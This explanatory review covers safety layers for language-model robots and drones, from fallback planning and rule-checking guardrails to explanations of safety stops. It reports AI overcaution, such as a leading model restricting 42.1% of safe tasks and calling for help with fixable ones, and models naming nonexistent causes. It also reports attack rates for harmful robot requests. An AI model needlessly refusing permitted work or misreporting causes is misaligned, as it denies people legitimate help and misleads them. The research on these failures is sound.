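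AESOP's fast detector looks for anything unusual. It uses a small language model to convert a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar meanings give similar values. It then compares the embedding with stored ones from the robot's normal operation. If *e* is the current embedding and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

*s* = −max cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ)

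The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is high when nothing in the robot's experience resembles the current scene. In the main experiments, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95% of normal scenes scored below it, which means about one normal scene in 20 triggers a false alarm.

An alarm starts a slower, larger language model rather than aborting the flight. The model receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field or on a car park. It either selects a fallback or classifies the unusual object as harmless, in which case the drone can continue.

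At every step, the planner calculates a path to the drone's goal and several recovery paths, each ending at a different safe place. All the recovery paths must be identical for the first *K* seconds, where *K* is the longest time that the slow model should take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, from which it can still reach every fallback. In practice, it usually slows and descends while it waits for the slow model's answer.

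Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen place within its planning horizon if it starts with at least one workable fallback, the slow model answers within *K*, and the drone moves as the equations predict. The proof does not cover whether the model chooses well.

### Drone and driving tests

To test the planner, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared after 1 to 4 seconds. They assumed the slow model took 1.5 seconds to respond. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction, and its possible landing sites included fields, a roof and a car park.

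| Planner | Reached the landing place that the model chose |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery path only after the model answers | 15% |
| Keeps several recovery paths but ignores the delay | 23% |
| Keeps several recovery paths open during the delay (AESOP) | 100% |

The middle planner's result shows that having several fallbacks is not enough. In one flight, the model received a list that included two fields, but the drone kept flying while it waited for the model to choose. By the time the model chose a field, the drone could no longer reach either one and came down in an unsafe area.

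AESOP's perfect score mostly confirms the proof, since the simulation met the proof's assumptions. The assumption about time is the weakest. Sinha and colleagues measured the delay from the drone's computer and found that, with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second would cover 28 metres while waiting for GPT-4. It could hover instead, if its battery allows, but a fixed-wing aircraft could not. Sinha and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the model's answer and studying whether a program could select a fallback when time runs out.

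They also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box among scattered objects. When another drone occupied the red box, the test drone diverted to a blue one, and when both were taken, it went to a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, but the slow model correctly let the landing continue. These demonstrations show that the whole system can run on a small onboard computer with a cloud connection, but they do not give a success rate.

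A drone that always reaches the chosen place can still fail if the slow model chooses to carry on when it should call for a fallback. In a text-based test about an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5, the model used on the real drone, did so in 82% and 28%. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so these error rates are out of date, but the planner works the same way with any model that answers in time.

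In the same setting, the fast detector classified 93% to 94% of scenes correctly using small language models, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. It had weaknesses in simulated driving, where the anomalies included a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights. The best text-based version caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms, but only after the researchers corrected the object detector's mistakes by hand. Without those corrections, its accuracy was about 70%. A version that worked directly from images had a false-alarm rate of 5% on familiar roads but 57% on new ones, because it flagged scenery that merely looked different.

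AESOP can tolerate more false alarms than a monitor that stops the robot, because most of them cause only a short slowdown. But at a false-alarm rate of 57%, the drone would spend much of its time slowing down and waiting for the slow model, so the detector still needs examples from the places where the robot will work.

### Language models as the main controller

In AESOP, ordinary control software flies the drone and the language model only chooses between fallbacks. That division of roles is starting to change. The November 2026 survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 have directly issued low-level robot commands in tests, although such models are still worse at handling objects than at other tasks.

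A language model in this role is the kind of main controller Simplex was designed for, because it is capable but nobody can verify it. The hard part is defining the recoverable region. A short formula is enough for braking in front of a bed, but for a robot arm pouring boiling water, the region would also have to cover the kettle, the cup and the hand holding it.

In an agenda that came out of a 2026 workshop programme on reliable robots, Zheng and colleagues still describe safe fallback as something for future systems. They list four possible responses (reduced autonomy, restricted working areas, requests for human help and a switch to cautious control rules) but report no tests of them.

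### Monitors that guide the robot to recovery

A backup that only stops the robot leaves it to somebody else to finish the task. Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, a poster from Lund University in Sweden, proposes a runtime monitor that protects people immediately and also helps the robot's planner find a way to continue. The poster sorts safety behaviours into four kinds:

| Kind | What the robot does | Example |
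|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Changes its behaviour for a while | Slows down or makes a small detour around a person |
| Self-recovering | Acts to resume or replace its plan | Retraces its steps or finds another route |
| Temporary | Waits in a safe state until the hazard has gone | Stops until the laser scanner is clear |
| Terminal | Stays in a safe state for good | Remains still after toppling or losing a sensor |

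As in AESOP, the monitor reacts first with a simple action, and the slower planner then looks for a new plan. But in Rizwan's system, the monitor's action can already be a first step towards recovery, such as backing out of a blocked corridor.

Rizwan tested this on a medicine-delivery robot with four hazards. For the first hazard, the monitor slowed the robot down, and it completed its task. For another, the monitor made it retract and switch to a different controller, which also worked. For the other two, the monitor stopped the robot and sent it back the way it had come. In one case the planner then found a longer route and the robot delivered the medicine. In the other it found no alternative, so the delivery failed.

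The robot completed three of four tasks, which shows that the approach can work, but four tasks are too few to estimate how often it would. The poster also does not specify whether the robot was real or simulated, and it includes no comparison with a robot that waited for each hazard to pass.

Retracing its path is an attractive fallback for a hospital delivery robot because the path was clear moments earlier. A nurse may have walked up behind the robot since then, so the safety monitor has to check the retreat like any other movement. If the planner finds no other route, someone has to be told that the medicine is not coming, because a robot that has abandoned the delivery looks much like one that is waiting for the corridor to clear.

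## Language-model robots whose plans are checked against rules

Most of the backup controllers in the previous section respond to sensor measurements such as distance and speed. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also do harm through an action whose danger depends on its meaning. A robot making tea, for example, could burn someone by pouring hot water over the hand holding the mug instead of into the mug. The kettle is about equally close to the person either way, and the arm moves just as gently, so a monitor of distance and force can't distinguish the two actions.

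Researchers are building more language-model robots. Dong and colleagues found that general-purpose AI agents operated the robot in about 1% of robotics papers at the start of 2026 and in 4.5% of those published in October. Language models first chose from a list of ready-made skills, then wrote programs for robots, and now sometimes send motor commands directly. Most of the safety layers described below suit the first approach, in which the plan is a list of named steps that a program can check before the robot moves.

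### Turning a sentence into a test

Suppose a care home has the rule "never carry a knife past a person", and the cook asks a robot to take a bread knife to the dining room. The language model plans five steps:

1. Go to the kitchen counter.
2. Pick up the knife.
3. Go to the corridor.
4. Go to the dining room.
5. Put the knife on the sideboard.

A resident is standing in the corridor. The safety layer first has to connect the general words of the rule to this scene, which engineers call grounding. Here "past a person" becomes "into the corridor", because the robot's map shows a person there. The safety layer can then write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time:

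G(holding(knife) → !at(corridor))

G means "always", the arrow means "implies" and the exclamation mark means "not". At every moment, if the robot is holding the knife, it must not be in the corridor.

A program then goes through the plan and tracks which statements are true. After step 2, the robot is holding the knife. Step 3 would move the robot into the corridor while it is still holding the knife, so the program rejects the plan.

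Other rules require the program to keep track of what the robot has done. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". In temporal logic, this is G(open(fridge) → F closed(fridge)), where F means "eventually". No single step breaks the rule, because the robot could still close the fridge later, so the program has to reject a plan that ends with the fridge open. To do this, it converts the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that here records whether the robot still has to close the fridge.

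When a step fails the test, the safety layer can block it, repair the plan or ask the user. If the resident enters the corridor after step 2, blocking leaves the robot in the kitchen with a knife in its gripper. A repaired plan might go through the pantry, if it passes the same test. The safety layer might also ask, "Someone is in the corridor. Should I wait or go through the pantry?"

The formula is cruder than the sentence it came from. It rules out the whole corridor even if the resident is 20 metres away, which could cause a false stop. It also lets the robot carry the knife past someone in the pantry until the safety layer adds a condition for that room.

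### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety layer that automatically applies general rules to the robot's surroundings. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software records the places it can reach and the objects and people it has found. A language model takes the rules, the map and a list of the robot's possible actions, works through each rule in turn, and writes conditions that name actual places. This model never receives the user's instructions, so they cannot persuade it to ignore a rule. A second program converts the conditions into an automaton and checks the robot's plan against it.

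Ravichandran and colleagues describe this second stage as producing a plan that follows the request as closely as the safety conditions allow. For the knife, that would mean going through the pantry instead of refusing the delivery. However, their algorithm returns the original plan if it passes and otherwise returns only the safety conditions, which rule out the corridor but do not contain a route through the pantry. The experiments are evidence that RoboGuard keeps unsafe plans from running, but they don't show that it finds good substitutes, because they don't measure how close the robot's behaviour came to the request.

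The simulations used maps of indoor and outdoor spaces, with objects and areas added or removed at random. In the hardest of the standard trials, the robot would have carried out 92.3% of harmful requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% in trials designed with full knowledge of how it works. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without RoboGuard.

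The team then used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. Without RoboGuard, the robot complied with all 35 harmful requests in the hardest set. With RoboGuard, it carried out none of them and completed all ten safe tasks. With only 35 trials, RoboGuard's true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. The safe tasks, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, provide little evidence about false stops because they don't come close to breaking a rule. A harder test would be to ask the robot to bring scissors to someone who needs them.

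### What happens after a violation

The Safety Chip blocks a step that breaks a rule and prompts the planner for another, with an explanation of the problem. Without the explanation, a language model is likely to propose much the same step again. In one test, a robot had to deliver a book under ten rules, one of which required it to turn on a coffee machine before picking up the book. When the planner proposed picking up the book too early, the Safety Chip blocked the step and reported that the machine was still off. The planner then sent the robot to the coffee machine and back for the book.

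On Spot, a four-legged robot, this method followed all the rules and completed 98% of the tasks. When the same language model received the rules along with its instructions, it followed them in only 34% of runs. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the Safety Chip correctly abandoned the task, while the planners without it tried to finish. The experiment covered only two basic tasks, and experts had checked the formulas beforehand. The planner used GPT-4, so the 34% figure is out of date as a measure of how well language models follow rules.

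Some violations happen while the robot is carrying out a step, after the plan has passed its check. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that understands images to write a short monitoring program for each stage of a task. While an arm carries a pan of food, for example, the program tracks points on the pan and reports a failure if the pan tilts more than 15 degrees. The arm halts at once, and the planner receives the reason and makes a new plan.

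In tests on a real arm, people moved or removed objects while it was working. The arm completed 90% to 97% of simple pick-and-place trials with Code-as-Monitor, compared with 60% to 87% when the safety layer repeatedly queried a vision model to check whether something had gone wrong. These figures measure finished tasks, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the monitor stopped the arm needlessly or missed a hazard. An immediate halt is also a questionable fallback for a tilted pan, because the pan stays tilted until the planner responds.

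Another system, RoboSafe, combines executable rules with a memory and two kinds of reasoning. Predictive reasoning could stop the robot from taking the knife into the corridor, and reflective reasoning could reveal that it had left a fridge open. The main experiments in *RoboSafe* (2025) use three GPT-4o planners in a simulated home and measure both safety and performance on ordinary tasks. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the system as tested in simulation and on a real robot.

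*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) groups RoboSafe with methods that block, replan or restrict unsafe actions. The paper's own system, for simulated laboratory robots, can allow an action, block it or modify it, for instance by limiting its speed. Of the three, modifying an action is closest to graceful degradation because the task continues, but it works only when a safe version of the action exists. For example, pouring hot water over someone's hand would still be dangerous if the robot did it more slowly.

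### Six ways to respond

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models choose the right response for the situation. The benchmark contains 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. For full marks, a model has to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step.

For four of the sixteen models tested, the table shows the share of image sequences on which each model met all three requirements. These shares are calculated from the published error rates for each stage.

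| Response | When it is right | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | 56% | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | 80% | 65% | 82% | 42% |
| Clarify | The robot needs more information | 78% | 82% | 76% | 12% |
| Constrain | The task is safe only with precautions | 51% | 48% | 34% | 20% |
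| Recover | An attempt failed, but the robot can put it right | 48% | 32% | 26% | 26% |
| Escalate | A person has to step in | 70% | 64% | 64% | 8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, with 61.5% on sequences and 56.1% on single images. The three leading models did worst on constrain and recover, the responses that keep a robot working safely when conditions are not ideal. Refusing a harmful request takes one correct judgement, but constraining a task also requires adequate precautions. GPT-6 Astra chose to constrain the task and identified the danger correctly in many sequences, but its precautions or next step were inadequate in 27.1% of them.

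Whether a robot should try to recover or escalate to a person depends on what it can still do. In one example, a robot has to unload an autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment with steam. It pulls the handle, presses the door release and turns the override key, but the door stays locked. The robot should then stop trying and call a technician.

### Over-stopping and under-reacting

The leading models tend to be too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 42.1% of the safe tasks shown as sequences, and GPT-6 Astra restricted 26.3%. They proceeded directly with the task in only 3.4% and 7.0%, respectively, of the cases that called for a refusal, a question, precautions or human help. Some smaller models were not cautious enough. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, proceeded directly in 88.3% of those cases and restricted 1.8% of the safe tasks.

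The same difference appears after a failed attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 called for help in 22.2% of the cases that a robot could have fixed alone, which wastes somebody's time. Qwen3.5-35B tried to recover in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person, which can make the damage worse.

Like false stops, unnecessary restrictions add up when real danger is rare. Suppose a care-home robot receives 1,000 requests, ten of which require special handling. At Claude Opus 5.5's benchmark rates, it would unnecessarily restrict about 417 of the 990 safe requests and go ahead without special handling on fewer than one of the other ten. Everyday requests would probably cause fewer errors than the benchmark, whose scenes were designed around hazards. An unnecessary restriction may also be only a question or an extra precaution rather than a false stop.

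Some of the measured errors are debatable. Three experts labelled a sample of the sequences without seeing the reference answers, and they accepted more than one response in 11.7% of cases. They did so in only 5% of the cases where the answer was to proceed, so ambiguity does not explain most of the over-caution.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers generated the images with a video model because staging the hazards would have been dangerous. The models being tested never controlled a robot and were never shown the results of their choices. The scores therefore measure how well the models judge a described situation, but a robot could still fail to carry out the right choice.

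### Wrong translations and missing rules

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage always enforces the safety conditions it receives, so the system's failures come from the earlier stage, where a language model can write the wrong conditions. In one set of simulations, the robot carried out 4.3% of harmful plans when the model reasoned step by step before writing the conditions, and 12.8% when it wrote them directly.

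Yang, Raman and colleagues measured the effect of translation errors by testing the Safety Chip with and without experts checking the formulas. One set of simulated tests used rules about the order in which to enter rooms, and the other used more varied household rules.

| Set-up | Kept room rules | Completed room tasks | Kept household rules | Completed household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner not told the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
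| Planner told the rules in words | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Wrong formulas let the planner break some rules and also blocked steps it needed to finish the task. Having an expert check each formula solves this in a factory, where the rules rarely change. But a care-home manager who adds a rule probably can't read temporal logic, so couldn't check the formula. Yang, Raman and colleagues suggest that the robot could confirm a rule's meaning through conversation, but they leave this for future work.

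LabGuard turns written laboratory rules into monitors, so that a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) blocks a robot from pouring one into the other. Yang, Ji and colleagues replayed 70 dangerous and 30 safe scenarios. Monitors made from automatic translations of the rules caught 41 of the dangers and raised seven false alarms, while those made from correct, human-checked translations caught 54 and raised four. Better translation could therefore help LabGuard catch 13 of the 29 dangers it missed with automatic translations. The other 16 needed kinds of monitor that LabGuard did not have, such as one that tracks whether a reaction is giving off heat.

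### Perception errors and delay

Even a correct rule protects only the people on the robot's map. If a linen trolley hides a resident in the corridor, the map shows nobody there and the robot's plan passes the check. RoboGuard has this weakness, and its developers state that it needs an accurate map. In one real trial, the map initially contained no people, so RoboGuard set no conditions about them. It added one after the robot detected somebody, which kept the robot from driving into them. That is the right response, but it works only if the robot detects the person early enough. The Safety Chip's simulated tests avoided the problem by reading the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator.

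The scene can also change after a plan has passed the check. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety layers in 1,000 simulated trials. The versions that checked actions beforehand, including one modelled on RoboGuard, were equally good at catching forbidden actions. But they detected none of the violations that developed during an action, whereas a monitor that kept running during the action detected 61.3%. The original RoboGuard updates its conditions when the map changes, so the simulated version may understate its performance, but it would still miss a hazard that doesn't change the map, such as a kettle starting to tip.

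A language model may also be too slow to check a robot that is already moving, so AESOP's drone slowed down while it waited for an answer. Code-as-Monitor and LabGuard reduce this problem by using a language model to prepare tests in advance, which an ordinary program then runs. This helps with dangers the tests cover, but an unexpected danger still requires a new assessment, and the robot needs a safe way to wait for it.

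### When the checker shares the planner's mistakes

A second language model that checks the first one's plans adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes. If a planner makes a dangerous error in 5% of tasks and a checker independently misses 5% of those errors, a dangerous plan gets through in 0.25% of tasks. But if the checker misses half of this planner's errors, the figure is 2.5%, ten times as high.

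RoboGuard's planner and checker could plausibly share errors, because its tests used GPT-4o for both planning and writing the safety conditions. Keeping the user's instructions away from the checker prevents one source of shared error, but the two models still have the same knowledge. RoboGuard failed in some cases that required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. If both models treat a hammer only as a tool, the automaton will enforce an incomplete rule.

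Using another company's model to check the planner's output may help, but probably less than it appears to. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that different companies' models may share training data and design choices. They call for ways to measure how often a planner and a checker fail together.

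### The argument over modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that a safety layer for these robots should be separate from the planner and consist of several specialised parts. A "decision gate" would check what a plan means, while an "action gate" would check each motor command against physical limits. They reason that a collision filter can't recognise when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model reacts too slowly to prevent a collision. Engineers could also test or replace one part without retraining the rest.

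The two gates would need to work together. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might reject the plan and freeze the robot with the pan still in its gripper. If the gates are coordinated, the action gate instead receives a wider safety zone around the child, 1 metre rather than 0.3 metres. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down further from the child. If it cannot keep that distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or refers it to a person.

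One opposing view is that developers should train safety into the model that controls the robot. This could prevent dangerous plans from arising and might cover situations for which nobody has written a rule. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that relying on it leaves nothing to stop the model's commands from reaching the motors when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation.

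EmbodiSafety trained a small model on safety examples, which raised its overall score on sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%. The trained model stopped trying to recover in cases that needed a person, but it also called for help in 55.6% of the cases it could have put right alone, up from 7.1%. Training can change how a model responds to danger, but here it replaced one kind of error with another and left most answers wrong.

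Others favour a single add-on, such as a collision filter, which, like the plain stop, is easier to certify. A second gate adds delay and another source of false stops. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that the action gate make cautious adjustments before the decision gate has finished.

The paper's case for using both gates is convincing because the kettle and knife examples show dangers that a collision filter misses. The claim that modular guardrails are *necessary* is stronger than the evidence supports, because the hot-pan example is a thought experiment and the paper does not test the design against a well-trained model with a simple collision filter.

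Coordination also weakens the separation between the gates, which the argument depends on. If the decision gate gives the action gate the wrong position for the child, both gates will protect the wrong place. An action gate with its own distance sensor could still stop the robot before a collision, but it would not detect that the pan was hot.

The decision gate also needs a plan it can parse. A language model that sends motor commands directly may never produce a step called "pour the water". The safety layer would then have to infer from the movement that the kettle was about to tip, and from the scene that a hand was underneath it.

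## A construction robot that answers questions about its stops

When the Safety Chip in the previous section blocks a step, it gives the robot's planner a reason so the planner can find another way. People standing next to a stopped robot need a reason too, but they usually get only a light or a beep. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for a construction robot that stores the reason for each intervention and uses it to answer workers' questions.

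### The safety state and the decision record

At each time *t*, the safety layer describes the situation as a safety state with four parts:

*S*ₜ = ⟨*H*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *P*⟩

- *H*ₜ is the human part, such as a worker's position, direction of movement and role.
- *R*ₜ is the robot's own condition, such as its position, speed and load.
- *E*ₜ is the environment, including blocked views and moving equipment.
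- *P* is the set of safety parameters, such as the minimum distance to a person and the minimum visibility confidence, a score for how reliably the sensors can see the area.

The task software proposes an action, and the safety layer tests it against constraints built from these parameters. *C*ₜ is the set of active constraints, meaning those that the current situation violates. If *C*ₜ is empty, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety layer substitutes a fallback, and a fixed order of priority settles which one if several constraints are active. It then stores the decision record, which Xu and colleagues call a decision trace:

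*D*ₜ = {*S*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *C*ₜ}

Here *u*ₜ is the chosen action. The safety layer writes the record as it makes the decision, so nobody has to work out the reason afterwards.

### Why, why not and what if

The program answers three kinds of question from this record. For "Why did you stop?", it looks up the constraint in *C*ₜ that triggered the stop. For "Why didn't you continue?", it finds the safety parameter that the worker's expected action would violate. For "What if I step back?", it copies the safety state, moves the worker in the copy, and tests the constraints again.

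Suppose the minimum distance is 1.5 metres and the minimum visibility confidence is 0.6. A worker is standing 1.2 metres away while a forklift blocks part of the robot's view. These invented numbers show what the program would find:

| Situation | Distance | Visibility | Active constraints | Can the robot continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.2 m | 0.52 | Distance and visibility | No |
| The worker steps back | 1.7 m | 0.52 | Visibility | No |
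| The forklift leaves | 1.2 m | 0.85 | Distance | No |
| Both | 1.7 m | 0.85 | None | Yes |

If the distance rule has priority, the robot may answer the "why" question by naming only the distance. If another constraint is also active, the worker can step back and the robot still won't move. The answer is true but incomplete, so a program that explains stops should check for other active constraints before it says what will let the robot move again.

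A what-if question can change the imagined worker, robot or surroundings, but the program always applies the same *P*. Otherwise, a worker in a hurry could override the robot's limit by asking, "What if you accepted a visibility of 0.5?" Engineers base such limits on stopping distances and sensor errors, which a conversation cannot change. A favourable answer is only a prediction, so once the worker has stepped back, the safety layer has to measure the real distance and test the constraints again before the robot moves.

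### The forklift and the steel beam

In the paper's main example, a wheeled robot with an arm carries a steel beam across a building site. A forklift crosses its field of view, visibility confidence falls below the required minimum, and the robot pauses. A worker asks why. The robot replies that something is blocking its view in Zone C, and confirms that it is the forklift near the column. The robot keeps a short memory of the dialogue to track which object or area they are discussing.

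The worker then asks, "What if I guide you past it manually?" The program builds a hypothetical state in which the worker is in a guidance zone beside the robot, and finds that this allows a different action. The robot offers to follow the worker, provided the worker stays within one metre on its right. When the worker agrees, the robot switches to this mode and resumes the task.

The example leaves some safety questions open. Elsewhere in the paper, a worker who comes within 1.5 metres triggers a stop, so a guide who stays within one metre would trigger one too, unless the manual mode has its own certified limit. The paper gives no such limit and doesn't say which rule has priority. The guide also doesn't restore the robot's view of the area behind the forklift, where a second worker could be standing. In a variant of the example, visibility falls to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6, and the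 robot slows down instead of pausing, although the paper's table of rules calls for a pause.

For their rule-based simulation, Xu and colleagues wrote a few constraints and traced how the program would respond in the construction scenario. This shows that a safety layer can answer questions from the same data it used to make a decision. Nobody has tested whether workers understand the answers, or whether the answers help them get the robot moving again sooner or more safely.

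### Why people ask contrastive questions

The idea that "why" usually means "why this and not that?" comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people seek explanations mainly when something differs from what they expected. The full question is "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what the person expected instead (the foil).

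People often leave out the foil, the alternative they have in mind. "Why did you stop?" could mean "rather than carry on", "rather than slow down" or "rather than drive around the forklift". Low visibility explains why the robot did not carry on, but if it can also lead to a slowdown, it does not explain why the robot stopped rather than slowed down. A contrastive answer is usually shorter than a complete one because it only has to explain the difference between the two cases. That suits listeners, who, according to Miller, rarely want every cause and expect the speaker to pick out one or two.

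Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who dispute that every such question has an unstated foil. They argue that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of events. When a robot has just stopped work, though, "rather than carry on" is a reasonable foil to assume by default, and the worker can ask a follow-up question.

Users may care more about questions other than "why". In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those stated a contrast. Participants also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. Questions about how the robot would handle possible problems rated highest, averaging 4.01, while why-questions ranked second to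 last of 12 categories, at 3.58. This supports letting people ask what-if questions. However, most of the robots in the study were working normally, and "why" may matter more to someone whose way is blocked by a stopped robot.

### A useful message in three sentences

A worker shouldn't have to start a conversation to get the basic facts. A good short explanation of a stop gives the cause, the consequence for people nearby and the condition for resuming. Here is one for the forklift example, next to an invented error code:

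| Error code | Short explanation |
|---|---|
| E-217 PROTECTIVE STOP | Paused because a forklift is blocking the camera's view. The beam is still raised, so keep clear of it. Work will resume automatically when the view is clear. |

The second sentence warns people about a danger that the stop has not removed. The third lets them decide whether to wait or move the forklift, and warns them about the automatic restart. The message leaves out the visibility score because a worker can do little with the number 0.52. Miller also found that people get less from probabilities than from causes. A technician can still look up the score in the decision record.

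It is less clear how much more detail to add. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated explanations with richer, more actionable information as more complete than an alternative. But differences in their ratings of the level of detail and the robot's dependability were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

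### Templates, retrieval and generated text

A robot can produce the words of an explanation in three ways:

| Method | How it works | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The robot displays a sentence that an engineer wrote for that type of stop | Engineers can check every sentence in advance | It cannot answer an unexpected question |
| Retrieval from the decision record | A program looks up the active constraints and measured values and puts them into a sentence | The answer uses the same data as the decision | It covers only what the safety layer stored |
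| Free generation | A language model reads the robot's logs and writes an answer | It can respond to any question in ordinary language | It may invent a cause |

Engineers can combine these methods by having a language model reword facts that another program has selected. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses this approach to explain how two robot plans differ. The facts come from an ontology, a structured description of the robot's knowledge. Most of the texts were acceptable, but one was unusually long and very hard to read. The paper recommends inspecting the output before using it.

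*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes an experiment that shows the risk of letting a language model choose the facts as well. It used a simulated robot that runs memory exercises and decides, for example, whether to repeat a sequence or end the session. The researchers ran the exercise with a typical user, then changed one characteristic, such as the user's attention, and found the first point at which the robot behaved differently. They then asked why it had done so. A correct answer had to include the changed characteristic.

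The researchers' own method searches a causal model, a map of how each variable affects the others. It found the changed characteristic in all 196 cases in which the robot's behaviour differed. Two language models given the same information found the characteristic in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. With the simpler prompt, the smaller model named nonexistent variables in 188 of its 190 usable answers, and the larger model did so in 8 of 195.

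Both language models were small enough to run on a single desktop computer, and current models would probably do much better. The causal method got its perfect score in simulation, where it ran the same functions that controlled the robot. On a real robot, its score would depend on how accurately engineers had modelled the surroundings. It returned as many as 37 explanations for a single question, so the system still needs a way to pick out the one or two that a person wants.

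A template filled in from the decision record seems best for the first message about a safety stop, since it is quick and easy to check. Love, Andriella and Alenyà also cite a user study in which people found templated explanations of robot failures more understandable and trustworthy than generated ones. A language model is more useful for interpreting follow-up questions, as long as its answers come from the record.

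### HEXAR: one explainer for each part of the robot

The construction robot has only a few safety rules. A home robot can fail in its planning, navigation or speech, and each part stores different data. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, a separate explainer for each of five software modules:

- **Task planning:** a language model reads the user's request, the plan and the status of each step.
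- **Navigation:** a language model reads filtered navigation logs.
- **Asking a person for help:** a causal model finds what would have made the attempt succeed.
- **Speech:** a template reports when a sentence took too long to say.
- **Recommending a pizza:** a statistical method finds the ingredient that most influenced the choice.

When somebody asks a question, a selector first checks whether a module has failed or the plan is invalid. If so, it calls the explainer for that module. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

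The researchers created 20 situations in a studio apartment, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person who refused to help. They ran each with three instructions and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 combinations. They compared HEXAR with two baselines. One was a single language model that received all the logs, and the other was a system that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers.

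| System | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Named the cause with nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model with all logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

Merging all five answers identified the root cause almost as often as HEXAR did, but produced false statements more than four times as often. In one situation, the robot could not bring coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables navigation. Both HEXAR and the merged answer gave that reason, but the merged answer also falsely said that the robot's plan had been wrong. A user who believed this might rewrite the instruction when they only needed to unplug the robot.

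The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the other case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, but the selector called the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information. That reply is better than a confident but made-up answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

These results are good evidence that choosing the relevant information before writing an explanation helps. They are weaker evidence about unexpected failures, because the researchers both built the explainers and chose the failures. Three of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which system had produced each one, and they rarely disagreed, but no outside users took part. This version of HEXAR calls only one explainer per question, so it might miss part of the answer when two modules fail together.

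### REFLECT: working out what happened from sensor data

HEXAR and the decision record rely on data from the robot's own software. An earlier system, described by Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, works out the cause of a failure mostly from what the robot saw and heard. It condenses the sensor history into three levels:

1. The first level describes the objects in each camera image, their positions and states, and any sounds.
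2. The second keeps only the moments when something changed, with a caption for each.
3. The third keeps the situation at the end of each subgoal, such as "put the pot on the burner".

A language model checks the subgoals in order. If one failed, the model reads the earlier captions to find out why. If all succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. In one simulated attempt to boil water, the robot reached the stove with an empty gripper. The captions recorded the sound of something dropping eight seconds earlier, so the model inferred that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

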